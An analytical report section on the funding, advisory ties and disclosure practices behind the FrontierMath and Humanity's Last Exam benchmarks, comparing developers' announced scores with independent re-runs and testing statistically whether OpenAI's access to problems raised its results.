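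## The developer ties of Humanity's Last Exam

The ties between Humanity's Last Exam and AI developers are less direct than OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI. No public record shows a developer paying for the exam, and no developer controls who may see the questions. Scale AI, which produced the exam with the Center for AI Safety, sells training data to developers, and Meta bought almost half of Scale AI five months after the exam's release. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was advising both xAI and Scale AI when the exam came out.

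### Who paid and who did the work

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI shared most of the costs. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, both provided money, computing power to run the models, and people to review and audit the questions. They also designed the exam together and ran the website that collected submissions. Scale AI alone sponsored the $500,000 in prizes, according to their joint call for questions, and staff from both organizations judged the entries. Neither has published what the rest of the project cost or how they split that cost.

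The journal paper lists ten people under the Center's name and more than 70 under Scale AI's. This suggests that Scale AI supplied more of the labor, although some of those people may have done only a few hours of checking. The Center supplied more of the leadership. Three of the four project leads worked there, and the fourth, Ziwen Han, worked at Scale AI. Hendrycks supervised for the Center, while Summer Yue and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, supervised for Scale AI.

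The contest rules barred the organizers, Scale AI's employees and its current contractors from winning prizes. The call for questions mentions no such bar for people who work at AI developers, so a Google engineer could apparently have won $5,000 for a question. That engineer would have known the answer even if the organizers kept the question private. With nearly 1,000 contributors, though, one such person could hardly have affected a score.

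### Scale AI's business

To train a model, a developer needs text from the internet, examples of good answers, and judgments about which of two answers is better. Scale AI hires people to produce the examples and judgments, partly through a subsidiary called Outlier. A chemist might write a worked solution to a problem, or compare two answers from a model and mark the better one. The developer then trains its model to give answers more like the preferred ones. Scale AI also sells evaluations of finished models. Its revenue in 2024 was about $870 million, and the prize money cost it less than 0.1% of that.

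A test on which the best models fail more than 90% of expert questions is good advertising for a company that sells expert-written data. Scale AI's web page calling for questions now ends with the line "Ready to break through your data bottleneck?" and an offer to match customers with experts. This is probably a standard footer, but the exam is close to the company's ordinary work, since Scale AI also pays contractors to write difficult questions with detailed solutions for developers.

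This commercial interest doesn't make the low scores wrong. The Center wanted a harder test too, and models were already scoring close to the maximum on the older ones.

Scale AI's business creates two more specific risks. Scale AI hosts a public leaderboard for the exam that ranks models from companies that may be its customers, and it could favor a good customer. It could also, perhaps by accident, include a private exam question in training data it sells. No public evidence suggests that either has happened. Outsiders can check for favoritism by running a model on the public questions and comparing the result with the leaderboard, but they have no similar way to check for leaked questions.

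Meta's investment made these risks more serious. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, reportedly without voting rights, and hired Wang to lead its own AI work. Google and OpenAI, both customers of Scale AI, reportedly cut back their business with it soon afterwards. They had reason to, since a company that prepares a developer's training data can learn a lot about its plans. The private exam questions deserve the same caution, because Scale AI is one of the two organizations that keep them and Meta's models are among those the exam is meant to measure.

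### Hendrycks's advisory roles

Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser in July 2023, the month Elon Musk launched the company. According to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, he had not expected the appointment. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, still listed the role in April 2025. It puts his pay at a symbolic $1 a year and states that he holds no equity.

His role at Scale AI became public on November 13, 2024, twelve days after the deadline for exam questions. Goldman (2024) found it on his LinkedIn profile and reported it in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. He told her that he had worked with the company on research and model evaluation for the past year and had no equity in it. The job paid $12 a year, which he joked was twelve times his pay at xAI.

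Hendrycks has also said that a conversation with Musk inspired the exam. He told the New York Times that Musk had looked at the questions in MMLU, Hendrycks's earlier benchmark, found them fit only for undergraduates and asked for questions at the level of a world-class expert (McKenna, 2025, *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam*). Hendrycks has given the only public account of this conversation.

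The Center for AI Safety's call for questions cited OpenAI's newest model, which a week earlier had performed about as well as possible on the most popular tests, and did not mention Musk. That model can't have prompted the project, because the organizers had already received questions from researchers at several universities. The two explanations are compatible, though, and anyone who followed MMLU scores in 2024 could have reached Musk's conclusion without him.

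Musk's only reported part in Humanity's Last Exam was a remark about the difficulty of tests, whereas OpenAI commissioned problems for FrontierMath, owned them and received most of the solutions. A critic could still object that the head of an AI developer asked for a harder test, his company's safety adviser helped build one, and the company used it in July 2025 to promote its new model, Grok 4.

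The difficulty filter may have given xAI an advantage. It did not include xAI's models, so it could have left in some questions that suited Grok. Any such effect was too small to notice in Grok 2's low score, and leaving out xAI's models was reasonable because they were not yet among the strongest.

### How openly the organizers disclosed these ties

Journalists reported both roles repeatedly, from early on. Reuters' report on the launch of the contest, *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024), described Hendrycks as an xAI adviser. The Star's *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column from the week of the release, identified him as an adviser to Scale AI. McKenna named both roles. The Center's website links to Goldman's article and to Peters and Roth's earlier report on the xAI role, *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise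 Musk's xAI* (2023). Anyone who looked him up would have found the connections, but in 2024 FrontierMath's contributors could not have found OpenAI's role that way.

The exam's own documents disclosed less. The two calls for questions do not mention the xAI role, and Phan and colleagues list Hendrycks only under the Center. The journal version of January 2026 is harder to defend. It says the authors "declare no competing interests", though it was submitted in May 2025, less than two weeks after the biography that listed Hendrycks as an xAI adviser. Nature's publisher encourages authors to declare unpaid advisory positions at companies. The journal version also lists Wang, a senior author, under Scale AI, although he moved to Meta while the paper was under review. The first page shows that Scale AI employees helped write the paper, but not that a developer owned 49% of the company.

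Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* covered at some length the exam's best-known promotional use, xAI's result. It noted that the result came from the company's internal testing but similarly omitted that the director of one of the exam's makers was an adviser to xAI. A reader deciding how much to trust the result would have wanted to know about the tie, even if it had no effect on the result.

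No prominent critic seems to have publicly accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest over the exam, and he has published no reply to such a charge. A personal blog, Wolfshead Online, called his appointment at xAI "a calculated alignment between power, optics, and ideology", but did so while attacking his warnings about AI risk.

He faced a similar charge over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he helped draft in 2024 and that the governor later vetoed. Critics pointed out that he had invested in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models, and argued that the bill would create customers for it. According to Goldman, he replied that he would sell his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

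Hendrycks's arrangements with xAI and Scale AI follow the same approach. He holds no shares and receives $13 a year in combined pay, so he does not get richer when Grok scores well. He does have other interests, since he keeps his influence as an adviser only while the companies want his advice, and the Center's test becomes better known when a large developer uses it. These are weaker motives than money, and nothing public suggests that he acted on them, for example by giving xAI private questions. The paper could easily have declared his roles and let readers judge for themselves.

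### An open test and a closed one

The organizers published 2,500 questions with their answers and asked developers not to train on them. They also kept two sets of questions private. The first, which they called small, dates from the original contest. They built the second from questions received after the release, which they describe as similar in difficulty and quality to the earlier ones.

| | FrontierMath | Humanity's Last Exam |
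|---|---|---|
| Who owns the questions? | OpenAI owns most of them | No developer; contributors entered their own work, and the organizers released the public set as open source |
| Who can see them? | Epoch AI sees all and OpenAI most; the public sees 12 | Anyone can see the 2,500 public questions; the organizers hold the private sets |
| Who can run the test? | Epoch AI on any model; OpenAI on most of the problems | Anyone, on the public questions |
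| Who can check for leakage? | Epoch AI, with the problems or solutions it withholds from OpenAI | The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with the private sets |

Under the exam's terms, no developer gets a privilege like OpenAI's. Google, Anthropic or a university can run the questions on as many versions of a model as xAI can. Outside experts can also look for wrong answers without permission, as several have done.

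The drawback is that every developer has the answers. A company faces no penalty for training on them against the organizers' request, and it can do so by accident if copies of the questions end up in its training data. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the exam in a separate part of its results table, because their developers had access to the questions.

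A private set can reveal this kind of contamination, but only if it is large enough. Suppose a model scores 45% on the 2,500 public questions and 40% on 300 private ones of equal difficulty. That five-point gap could be due to chance, since even an uncontaminated model would show gaps of up to about six points in 95% of comparisons. With 100 private questions, the margin would be about ten points. The comparison could therefore miss a modest leak, though it would easily expose a developer that had trained on the whole answer key.

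The check also can't detect a developer that trains its model on large numbers of similar questions, because this would raise the public and private scores together. The LessWrong post *Grok 4 Various Things* says xAI probably did something like this before July 2025. It doesn't call this cheating exactly, but suggests that xAI trained heavily with benchmark results as a main goal, which would explain why Grok 4 did better on tests than in practical use. If that is right, xAI could have raised its scores without help from its safety adviser.

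The private questions are also only partly private. Before accepting a question, the organizers sent it to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so its wording, but not its answer, passed through those companies' servers. The same happens when Epoch AI tests a model on the developer's servers. These companies say that by default they do not train on business customers' data, but outsiders cannot verify this.

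The organizers have also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they will update with new questions. A model can't have memorized a question written after its training ended. But scores from editions with different questions will be harder to compare.

An open test seems fairer for comparing developers, because any advantage from the public answers is available to all of them. A closed test is better for measuring how much a model can do, provided that no developer has the answers. In FrontierMath's case, the developer that paid for the test had the answers, and no other developer did.

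### The Center's own advice about capabilities

Hendrycks had earlier advised safety researchers to avoid work that makes AI more capable in general. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), he and Mantas Mazeika, who later helped organize the exam, argued that safety research should improve the balance between safety and capabilities. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to build more capable models, so a safety researcher who does the same adds little and may bring dangerous systems closer. A better project, by this standard, would help a model notice unfamiliar inputs without making it better at reasoning.

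Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire that asks researchers whether their project would improve or facilitate research toward general goals such as reasoning and planning, and whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill that the project studies. For an exam of graduate-level questions, the second answer is plainly yes. The first depends on how one reads "facilitate". The exam does not change any model, but a developer can use it to decide which of two training methods works better. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer decides whether a project is worthwhile.

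*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made a related point about benchmarks. Hendrycks, Phan and Gatti co-wrote the paper, which appeared less than two months before the call for exam questions. Ren and colleagues combined each model's scores on ordinary capability tests, such as MMLU, into one number. Across dozens of models, they checked how closely this number correlated with scores on tests that people call safety tests. For many of these, including a popular test of truthfulness, the correlation was high. A developer could therefore make a model more capable in the usual way, see its "safety" score rise, and claim to have made it safer. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing, and recommended that safety researchers develop measures that don't simply rise with general capability.

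Humanity's Last Exam would fail as a safety benchmark by this standard, since it deliberately measures general knowledge and reasoning. But the organizers never presented a high score as a sign of safety. They accurately described the exam as a measure of how close AI systems are to expert level. The charge of safetywashing doesn't fit the exam itself, though it would fit a developer that called its model safer because of its score.

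It is less clear whether the 2022 advice applies, because it mainly targets research that improves models rather than research that measures them. A rule against all capability measurement would hinder safety work, since people preparing for dangerous capabilities need to know what models can do. Some capability tests also give developers little to advertise. In 2024, the Center and Scale AI released WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so a higher score is a reason for concern. The researchers published the test with a method for removing such knowledge from models.

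The exam is different because developers want to score highly on it. Hendrycks had good reason to expect this, since MMLU had more downloads than any similar dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and he had watched developers compete on it for years. So the fairest reading is that his advice allowed the exam only if the "common reference point" it offered scientists and policymakers was useful enough to justify giving developers another target.

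## Announced scores and independent re-runs

OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score for o3 six weeks after Epoch AI announced the benchmark, and a Humanity's Last Exam score for a new research tool less than two weeks after that exam came out. OpenAI's first two FrontierMath scores were about two and a half to three times what Epoch AI later measured. Differences in test settings probably explain much of the gap. Developers usually disclosed some of their settings, though often not next to the headline score.

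### o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2%. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. A developer can increase it by letting the model think for longer, or by having it write many answers and submit the most common one. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a problem in 30% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are scattered over dozens of different numbers. It will usually fail with one attempt, but with a hundred attempts the right answer will almost always be the most common. OpenAI did not say which method it used for o3.

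Epoch AI published its own results on April 18, 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public. The released model scored about 10%. According to Gülen, OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, so a careful reader could have seen that 25% was the top of a range.

The gap was wider for o3-mini, a smaller model launched on January 31, 2025. OpenAI reported in its launch post that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool. Epoch AI got 11%. OpenAI called its numbers provisional and noted that the chart above them showed performance without tools. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath complained that it was hard to find out something as basic as a model's score.

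Both organizations' figures put o3-mini ahead of o3, so either set could be used to compare the two OpenAI models. Comparisons with other companies' models were less reliable, because OpenAI set the result of its own, more generous test beside the "under 2%" that earlier models had scored in Epoch AI's November tests. Epoch AI's 10% was still at least five times the earlier scores, but the advance was less than half as large as the announcement suggested.

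### Possible causes of the gap

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's runs and could only list possible explanations. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* names more test-time compute, a more powerful scaffold and a different set of problems. Other groups added that the model itself had changed.

More compute almost certainly played a part. Chen had said as much about o3, and Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer later wrote that OpenAI's results used drastically more reasoning time than ordinary users get. Epoch AI's own token limit also lowered scores somewhat. Epoch AI raised that limit tenfold in November 2025, to the current one million tokens, because models were increasingly reaching it, so the limit in April was probably about 100,000. Epoch AI can measure the limit's effect on any released model by running it with several limits, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how much computation o3 used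 in December.

Epoch AI publishes its scaffold's prompt and code, along with logs of models working on the public problems, so anyone can see what help a model had. OpenAI has not published the equivalent for its runs, so outsiders cannot inspect the scaffold it used.

The evidence that OpenAI changed the model is better, because an outside group tested both versions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI abstract puzzles, had tested a preview of o3 in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the foundation found the released model significantly weaker. The foundation described the public o3 as a different model "tuned for chat/product use", and every version on sale used less compute than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI confirmed that the company had optimized the model to be cheaper and more useful in general,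 according to Candid.Technology. This explanation works less well for o3-mini, which OpenAI released on the day it announced the score. The FrontierMath contributor suspected that OpenAI had reported a stronger internal version of o3-mini too, but ARC Prize's comparison covers only o3.

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI and Epoch AI tested on different problems. OpenAI may have used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290 private ones from February 2025. A quarter of 180 is 45. If Epoch AI kept the old problems in the larger set, and the released o3 solved the same 45 but none of the others, it would have scored 16%. Epoch AI had also removed ten problems to publish them. If all ten were among the 45, the score would have been 12%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI found. But that would be a remarkable coincidence, and the same calculation for o3-mini gives about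 17%, well above the 11% it scored. Different problems may have widened the gap, but they can't explain all of it for both models.

Even the figure of 180 problems is uncertain. A single run on 180 problems could not produce 25.2%, because 45 correct answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%. OpenAI must have averaged several runs or used a different number of problems. Epoch AI could resolve most of this uncertainty by scoring the released models on the old set alone.

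A less innocent possibility is that OpenAI's ownership of the problems helped its models. Checking this requires comparing the models' scores on problems OpenAI had with their scores on problems Epoch AI withheld.

### One score for easy and hard problems

Even if independently confirmed, o3's 25% score would have been hard to interpret. When OpenAI announced the model, about a quarter of FrontierMath's problems were in Tier 1, the easiest, half in Tier 2 and a quarter in Tier 3. A model could score 25% by solving every Tier 1 problem and nothing else, or by solving a quarter of each tier. The first model would be comparable to an excellent student, while the second would sometimes do what a young researcher does. OpenAI's headline score did not distinguish between these cases, and some readers assumed that all the problems were at research level.

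OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 28% of Tier 3 and over 32% of the whole set, which implies about 33% on the two easier tiers. Such similar scores are odd for tiers that are supposed to differ greatly in difficulty. When Epoch AI ran o3-mini at medium effort, the model solved a far larger share of Tier 1 than of Tier 2 or Tier 3. The effort settings differed, so both findings could be right.

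Even people who knew the problems well misjudged the score. Glazer himself was the observer who expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A former silver medallist there, who wrote *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, later tried o3-mini on competition problems and could not get it to solve any recent olympiad problem. It also failed repeatedly on a problem from a Hungarian school contest that four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader had solved that December. In that problem, a grasshopper jumps along the positive whole numbers, landing on each exactly once, and the solver must determine whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive whole number exactly once.

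The writer attributed the result to the different skills required for olympiad proofs and FrontierMath's final answers. The experiment was informal, and the writer used the ordinary chat version, which had much less reasoning time than the model got in OpenAI's own tests. Still, a reader who knew only the 32% score would have expected o3-mini to do better than the schoolchildren on the same grasshopper problem.

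### Deep Research and Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) lists Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam as 26.6%, compared with 13.0% for the next best model, o3-mini. According to a note on the table of scores, Deep Research had browsing and Python tools. Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter, called the comparison somewhat unfair because no other model in the table had these tools.

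TechRadar's *OpenAI's Deep Research smashes records for the world's hardest AI exam* announced "a 183% improvement in less than two weeks". That is the increase from 9.4%, the score of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, to 26.6%, the score of Deep Research. DeepSeek-R1 had no tools and took only the questions without images, so the figure compares two companies' models under different rules and doesn't measure improvement in either one.

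The table also combined the effect of tools with that of a stronger model, since Deep Research ran on a version of o3 that OpenAI had not yet released. At its launch five months later, xAI reported scores for o3 of 21% without tools and 24.9% with them, which suggests that the model mattered more. This comparison is rough, because the questions had changed slightly by then and the versions of o3 were different. OpenAI could have allowed a better one by adding a row for its new model without tools.

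Web access is a particular problem for this exam because its questions and answers are public. On the same launch page, OpenAI said that answers to another benchmark, GAIA, had leaked online and that it had blocked several websites to keep the test fair. It mentioned no such block for Humanity's Last Exam. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, the exam's organizers identified questions that were too easy to look up by giving models a search tool and checking by hand the questions that the models answered only with its help. The organizers finished removing these questions in April 2025, two months after OpenAI announced its score, so the 26.6% includes questions that they later considered unsuitable.

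Grok 4's launch on July 9, 2025 relied even more on the exam. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported that Elon Musk presented the model in a livestream about its benchmark records. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) claimed that Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model on each question, was the first model to score 50% on Humanity's Last Exam. It added only further down that the exact figure, 50.7%, was for questions without images. On the full exam, Heavy scored 44.4% with tools.

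The missing words mattered. If xAI used the same setup for both scores, Heavy correctly answered only about one in twenty questions with images.

xAI handled the comparison with competitors better than OpenAI had, because it published results for three models both with and without tools. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
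|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 points |
| o3 | 21.0% | 24.9% | 3.9 points |

Tools helped Grok 4 about three times as much as they helped o3, likely in part because xAI had trained Grok 4 to use them. Readers therefore can't correct a score for tools by subtracting a fixed number of points.

Journalists misreported the test settings within a day. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Grok 4 had solved more than 44% of the questions without any external applications, but that score came from Grok 4 Heavy using Python and the internet. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* made the same mistake.

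Outsiders confirmed the lowest of xAI's scores. Scale AI, which tests models without tools, listed Grok 4 at 24.5% on its leaderboard (University of Sydney, 2026), within a point of xAI's 25.4%. The leaderboard can't be used to check the 38.6% or the 44.4%. xAI had arranged an outside check for another test, ARC-AGI-2. The head of the ARC Prize Foundation told Scientific American that the foundation had run Grok 4 on problems xAI had never seen and had approved the slide before the launch.

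xAI's launch page did not mention FrontierMath. Epoch AI then ran Grok 4 on Tier 4, at xAI's expense, and published a score of 2%, or one problem out of 48. Connection errors affected eight of the 48 attempts, so the true figure could be higher. Epoch AI later tested Heavy by hand through its website. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Heavy lagged behind OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which set a record of 13%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved one problem fewer.

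### Ten launches

By 2026, developers routinely reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table below covers ten launches by five developers. Where the launch posts above do not give a score, the announced figure comes from AI Stats, There's An AI For That or Vellum, which collect such scores, or from SiliconANGLE for GPT-5 Pro. The outside results for 2026 models come mostly from Scale AI's leaderboard, as of February and May 2026.

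| Launch | Announced score and settings | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI, January 2025) | FrontierMath 32%, with Python | Epoch AI: 11% |
| Deep Research (OpenAI, February 2025) | HLE 26.6%, with browsing and Python | Not on Scale AI's leaderboard, which excludes tools |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | HLE 25.4% without tools, 38.6% with; Heavy 44.4% with tools | Scale AI: 24.5% without tools |
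| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | FrontierMath 26%, with Python; HLE 35%; GPT-5 Pro 42% on HLE with tools | Scale AI: GPT-5 25.3% on HLE without tools |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | HLE 53.1%, setting not listed | Scale AI: 34.4% without tools |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, February 2026) | HLE 44.4%, apparently without tools | Scale AI: 46.4% without tools |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 2026) | HLE 58.7%, with tools | Scale AI: 44.3% without tools |
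| Muse Spark (Meta, April 2026) | HLE 42.8%, apparently without tools; 58.4% in its "Contemplating" mode with tools | Scale AI: 40.6% without tools |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, April 2026) | HLE 46.9%, apparently without tools; 54.7% with tools | Scale AI: 36.2% without tools |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | FrontierMath Tier 4 97.6%; HLE 57.2%, with tools | Epoch AI lists 100% as the best Tier 4 score by any model |

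OpenAI made all three launches that cited FrontierMath, while all five developers cited Humanity's Last Exam. This fits the terms of access to the two tests. The list can't show how often developers leave the tests out, because the websites record only launches with a reported score.

Four of the models have announced scores without tools that can be compared with Scale AI's. Scale AI's scores for Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark were within about two points of the announced ones, which is roughly the leaderboard's margin of error. Its score for Claude Opus 4.7 was almost 11 points lower than the one Anthropic announced. Scale AI may have let the model think less, but the published figures don't establish the cause of the gap.

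Scale AI's scores show no clear pattern of helping Meta against its competitors, despite the worry that Scale AI might favor Meta, its part-owner. Scale AI gave Meta's Muse Spark a slightly lower score than Meta had. Anthropic's model lost far more, but Google's gained.

The highest scores on Humanity's Last Exam involve tools, and these are the scores outsiders have checked least. LLM Stats, another website that collects results, listed scores for 74 models on the exam and marked every one as self-reported. The video-call company Zoom built a separate ranking for models with tools, *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, and complained that existing lists often mixed results on the full exam with results on the questions without images.

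OpenAI's Deep Research table had put scores with tools beside scores without them. Six months later, OpenAI was more careful about such comparisons on at least one test, the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. In a note to its GPT-5 announcement, it warned readers not to compare the two kinds of AIME score directly.

### GPT-6 Astra and the charge of marketing

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a Humanity's Last Exam comparison that Astra lost. Developers would be expected to leave out such results if they used these tests only as advertising. OpenAI's table gave Astra 57.2% on the exam with tools. According to Vellum, the same row showed three Anthropic models well ahead: Claude Fable 5.1 with 65.0%, Claude Fable 5 with 63.8% and Claude Opus 5 with 63.6%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that Astra came last in that row.

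The text of OpenAI's announcement emphasized FrontierMath, the test that OpenAI had paid for and won. It claimed that Astra "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". The exact figure was 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI scores, compared with 87.8% for Fable 5.1. Only the announcement's table showed that Anthropic led on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic also led in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, an independent set of runs, where its models had the three highest scores in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 was first at 61.4%.

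OpenAI may have published the row in which it lost only because customers would have noticed if it were missing. That would still count in the exam's favor, because it would show that a widely followed test can pressure a company into publishing an unflattering score. This pressure doesn't always work, since xAI said nothing about FrontierMath.

These launches support the critics' claim that developers use the two tests to sell models. They also show companies choosing favorable settings and putting the largest number first. But they are poor evidence that Epoch AI or the Center for AI Safety built the tests for that purpose, because developers advertise with almost any respected test. On its launch page for Grok 4, xAI also promoted results on the AIME and the USA Mathematical Olympiad, neither of which was created to promote chatbots. OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath is a better argument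 for the critics, but it applies to only one of the tests.

A test used for promotion can still inform the public. OpenAI used FrontierMath to advertise o3, and Epoch AI then used it to show that the released model was much weaker than the advertisement suggested. Outsiders could not have made that correction if OpenAI had relied on a private test. But the correction came four months late, because Epoch AI had to wait for OpenAI to release the model. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's claim about how well o3 did on FrontierMath.

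## Did access raise OpenAI's scores?

If OpenAI's models gained from the FrontierMath solutions OpenAI holds, they should do better on those problems than on the ones whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. Epoch AI has published this comparison for three OpenAI models. None of the gaps is clear evidence of a leak, and on the hardest problems all three models did better on the ones OpenAI could not see. But the sets of problems are small, and nobody has shown that they are equally difficult.

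### GPT-5.4 Pro on visible and withheld problems

Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 Pro on all 338 private problems and reported a percentage score for each set. The table shows these scores converted to counts, with a 95% interval for each gap. "Visible" problems are those whose solutions OpenAI has.

| | Visible, solved | Withheld, solved | Visible minus withheld | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points | −4 to +25 |
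| Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points | −57 to −3 |

In Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction a leak would produce. But if access gave no advantage and the two sets were equally hard, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 17% of the time (p = 0.17). Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, gives a little above 20%. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant only when this probability is below 5%, so Epoch AI was right to say that this gap was not significant.

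Access could still have given OpenAI an advantage. With only 53 withheld problems, the comparison would detect a true gap of about 21 points four times out of five, but a true gap of 10 points only about one time in four. It can rule out memorization of every visible solution, because a model that had done this would score close to 100% on those problems and 42% on the rest, a gap of almost 60 points. A smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed and still matter to someone comparing two companies' models. Based on the withheld problems alone, GPT-5.4 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 would be 42% instead of the published 50%, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

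The Tier 4 gap is three times as large and is in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. Fisher's test gives about a 7% chance that 18 successes spread at random among the 48 problems would be divided between the visible and withheld sets at least this unevenly. A plain z-test gives 3%, which would count as significant, but it relies on an approximation that works poorly for sets of 20 and 28. Epoch AI's statement that the Tier 4 gap isn't significant therefore holds under the more suitable test, but only narrowly.

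### The same pattern in earlier models

Two earlier OpenAI models had also done better on the withheld Tier 4 problems than on the visible ones. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice in October 2025, and the model solved eight problems at least once, five of them withheld. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved half of the withheld problems and fewer than a fifth of the visible ones.

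| Model | Visible, solved (of 28) | Withheld, solved (of 20) | p-value (Fisher's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) | 0.07 |

Epoch AI says a grading error denied GPT-5 Pro credit for one more problem. Whichever set that problem belongs to, the model still did better on the withheld problems.

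GPT-5.2 Pro's gap is significant by the usual standard, but in the opposite direction from what a leak would produce. Epoch AI described this as "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model had learned the test's own problems at the expense of similar ones. That is fair, but the three rows are not independent tests. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved, so the rows largely count the same successes. If the 20 withheld problems happen to be easier, every new model will show the same pattern.

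GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the visible problems than on the rest in Tiers 1–3, but 30 points lower on them in Tier 4. Access to solutions could explain the first gap but not the second. If the true gap were the same in both parts of the benchmark, chance would produce results this far apart only about 1% of the time. The visible problems therefore probably differ from the rest in some way besides access, most likely in difficulty or in the number of faulty problems.

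Epoch AI has not explained how it chose the problems to withhold. In Tiers 1–3, the withheld problems were probably not a random sample, because in January 2025 OpenAI already had a large fraction of the others while Epoch AI was still "finalizing" a withheld set of 50. Problems from a later batch could be harder because the question writers had learned which kinds of problems models tend to get wrong. In that case, GPT-5.4 Pro's lower score on them would not be due to access.

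There are no such published figures for o3, the model that started the dispute. A footnote to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, from October 2025, reports no statistically significant difference between the two sets for OpenAI's models, but it doesn't name the models or give their scores. Figures for o3 might not be conclusive anyway. It solved about 10% of the problems in Epoch AI's run, or roughly 29. If there was no leak, about five of those should be among the 53 withheld problems, but even a result of only two could be due to chance.

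Recent models have the opposite problem, because they solve nearly everything. OpenAI announced a 98% score for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, which means the model missed one of the 41 problems that Epoch AI scores. Scores on the two sets can't differ by more than about eight points, whichever set contains the missed problem. Epoch AI's three published comparisons therefore come from a period of about five months when OpenAI's models could solve some Tier 4 problems but not most.

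### Romer's objection and his prediction

The comparison in Tiers 1–3 is also open to Paul Romer's objection that OpenAI, which has the questions, could pay someone to solve the 53 problems whose solutions were withheld. Romer added that it might simply buy the answers from the people who wrote the problems for Epoch AI. He compared the arrangement to a school test for which "rich-kid Sam" gets every question in advance and hires help, while the other students first see the questions on the day. He argued that it would be a sham to call this fair just because a few of Sam's questions came without solutions.

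The plan would be cheap. Epoch AI's job postings offered up to $1,000 for a problem, and at that rate 53 solutions would cost $53,000. If OpenAI had bought them and trained a model on everything it held, the model's scores on the visible and withheld problems would have risen together, so Romer is right that comparing those scores in Tiers 1–3 could not detect it. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

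The Tier 4 comparison could test whether access raised OpenAI's scores, because Epoch AI withheld questions there as well. If OpenAI had trained on the 28 Tier 4 problems it was given, its models should have done worse on the other 20. All three models did better on those 20. OpenAI could still have cheated only on the lower tiers, but it is hard to see why, since its Astra announcement singled out Tier 4.

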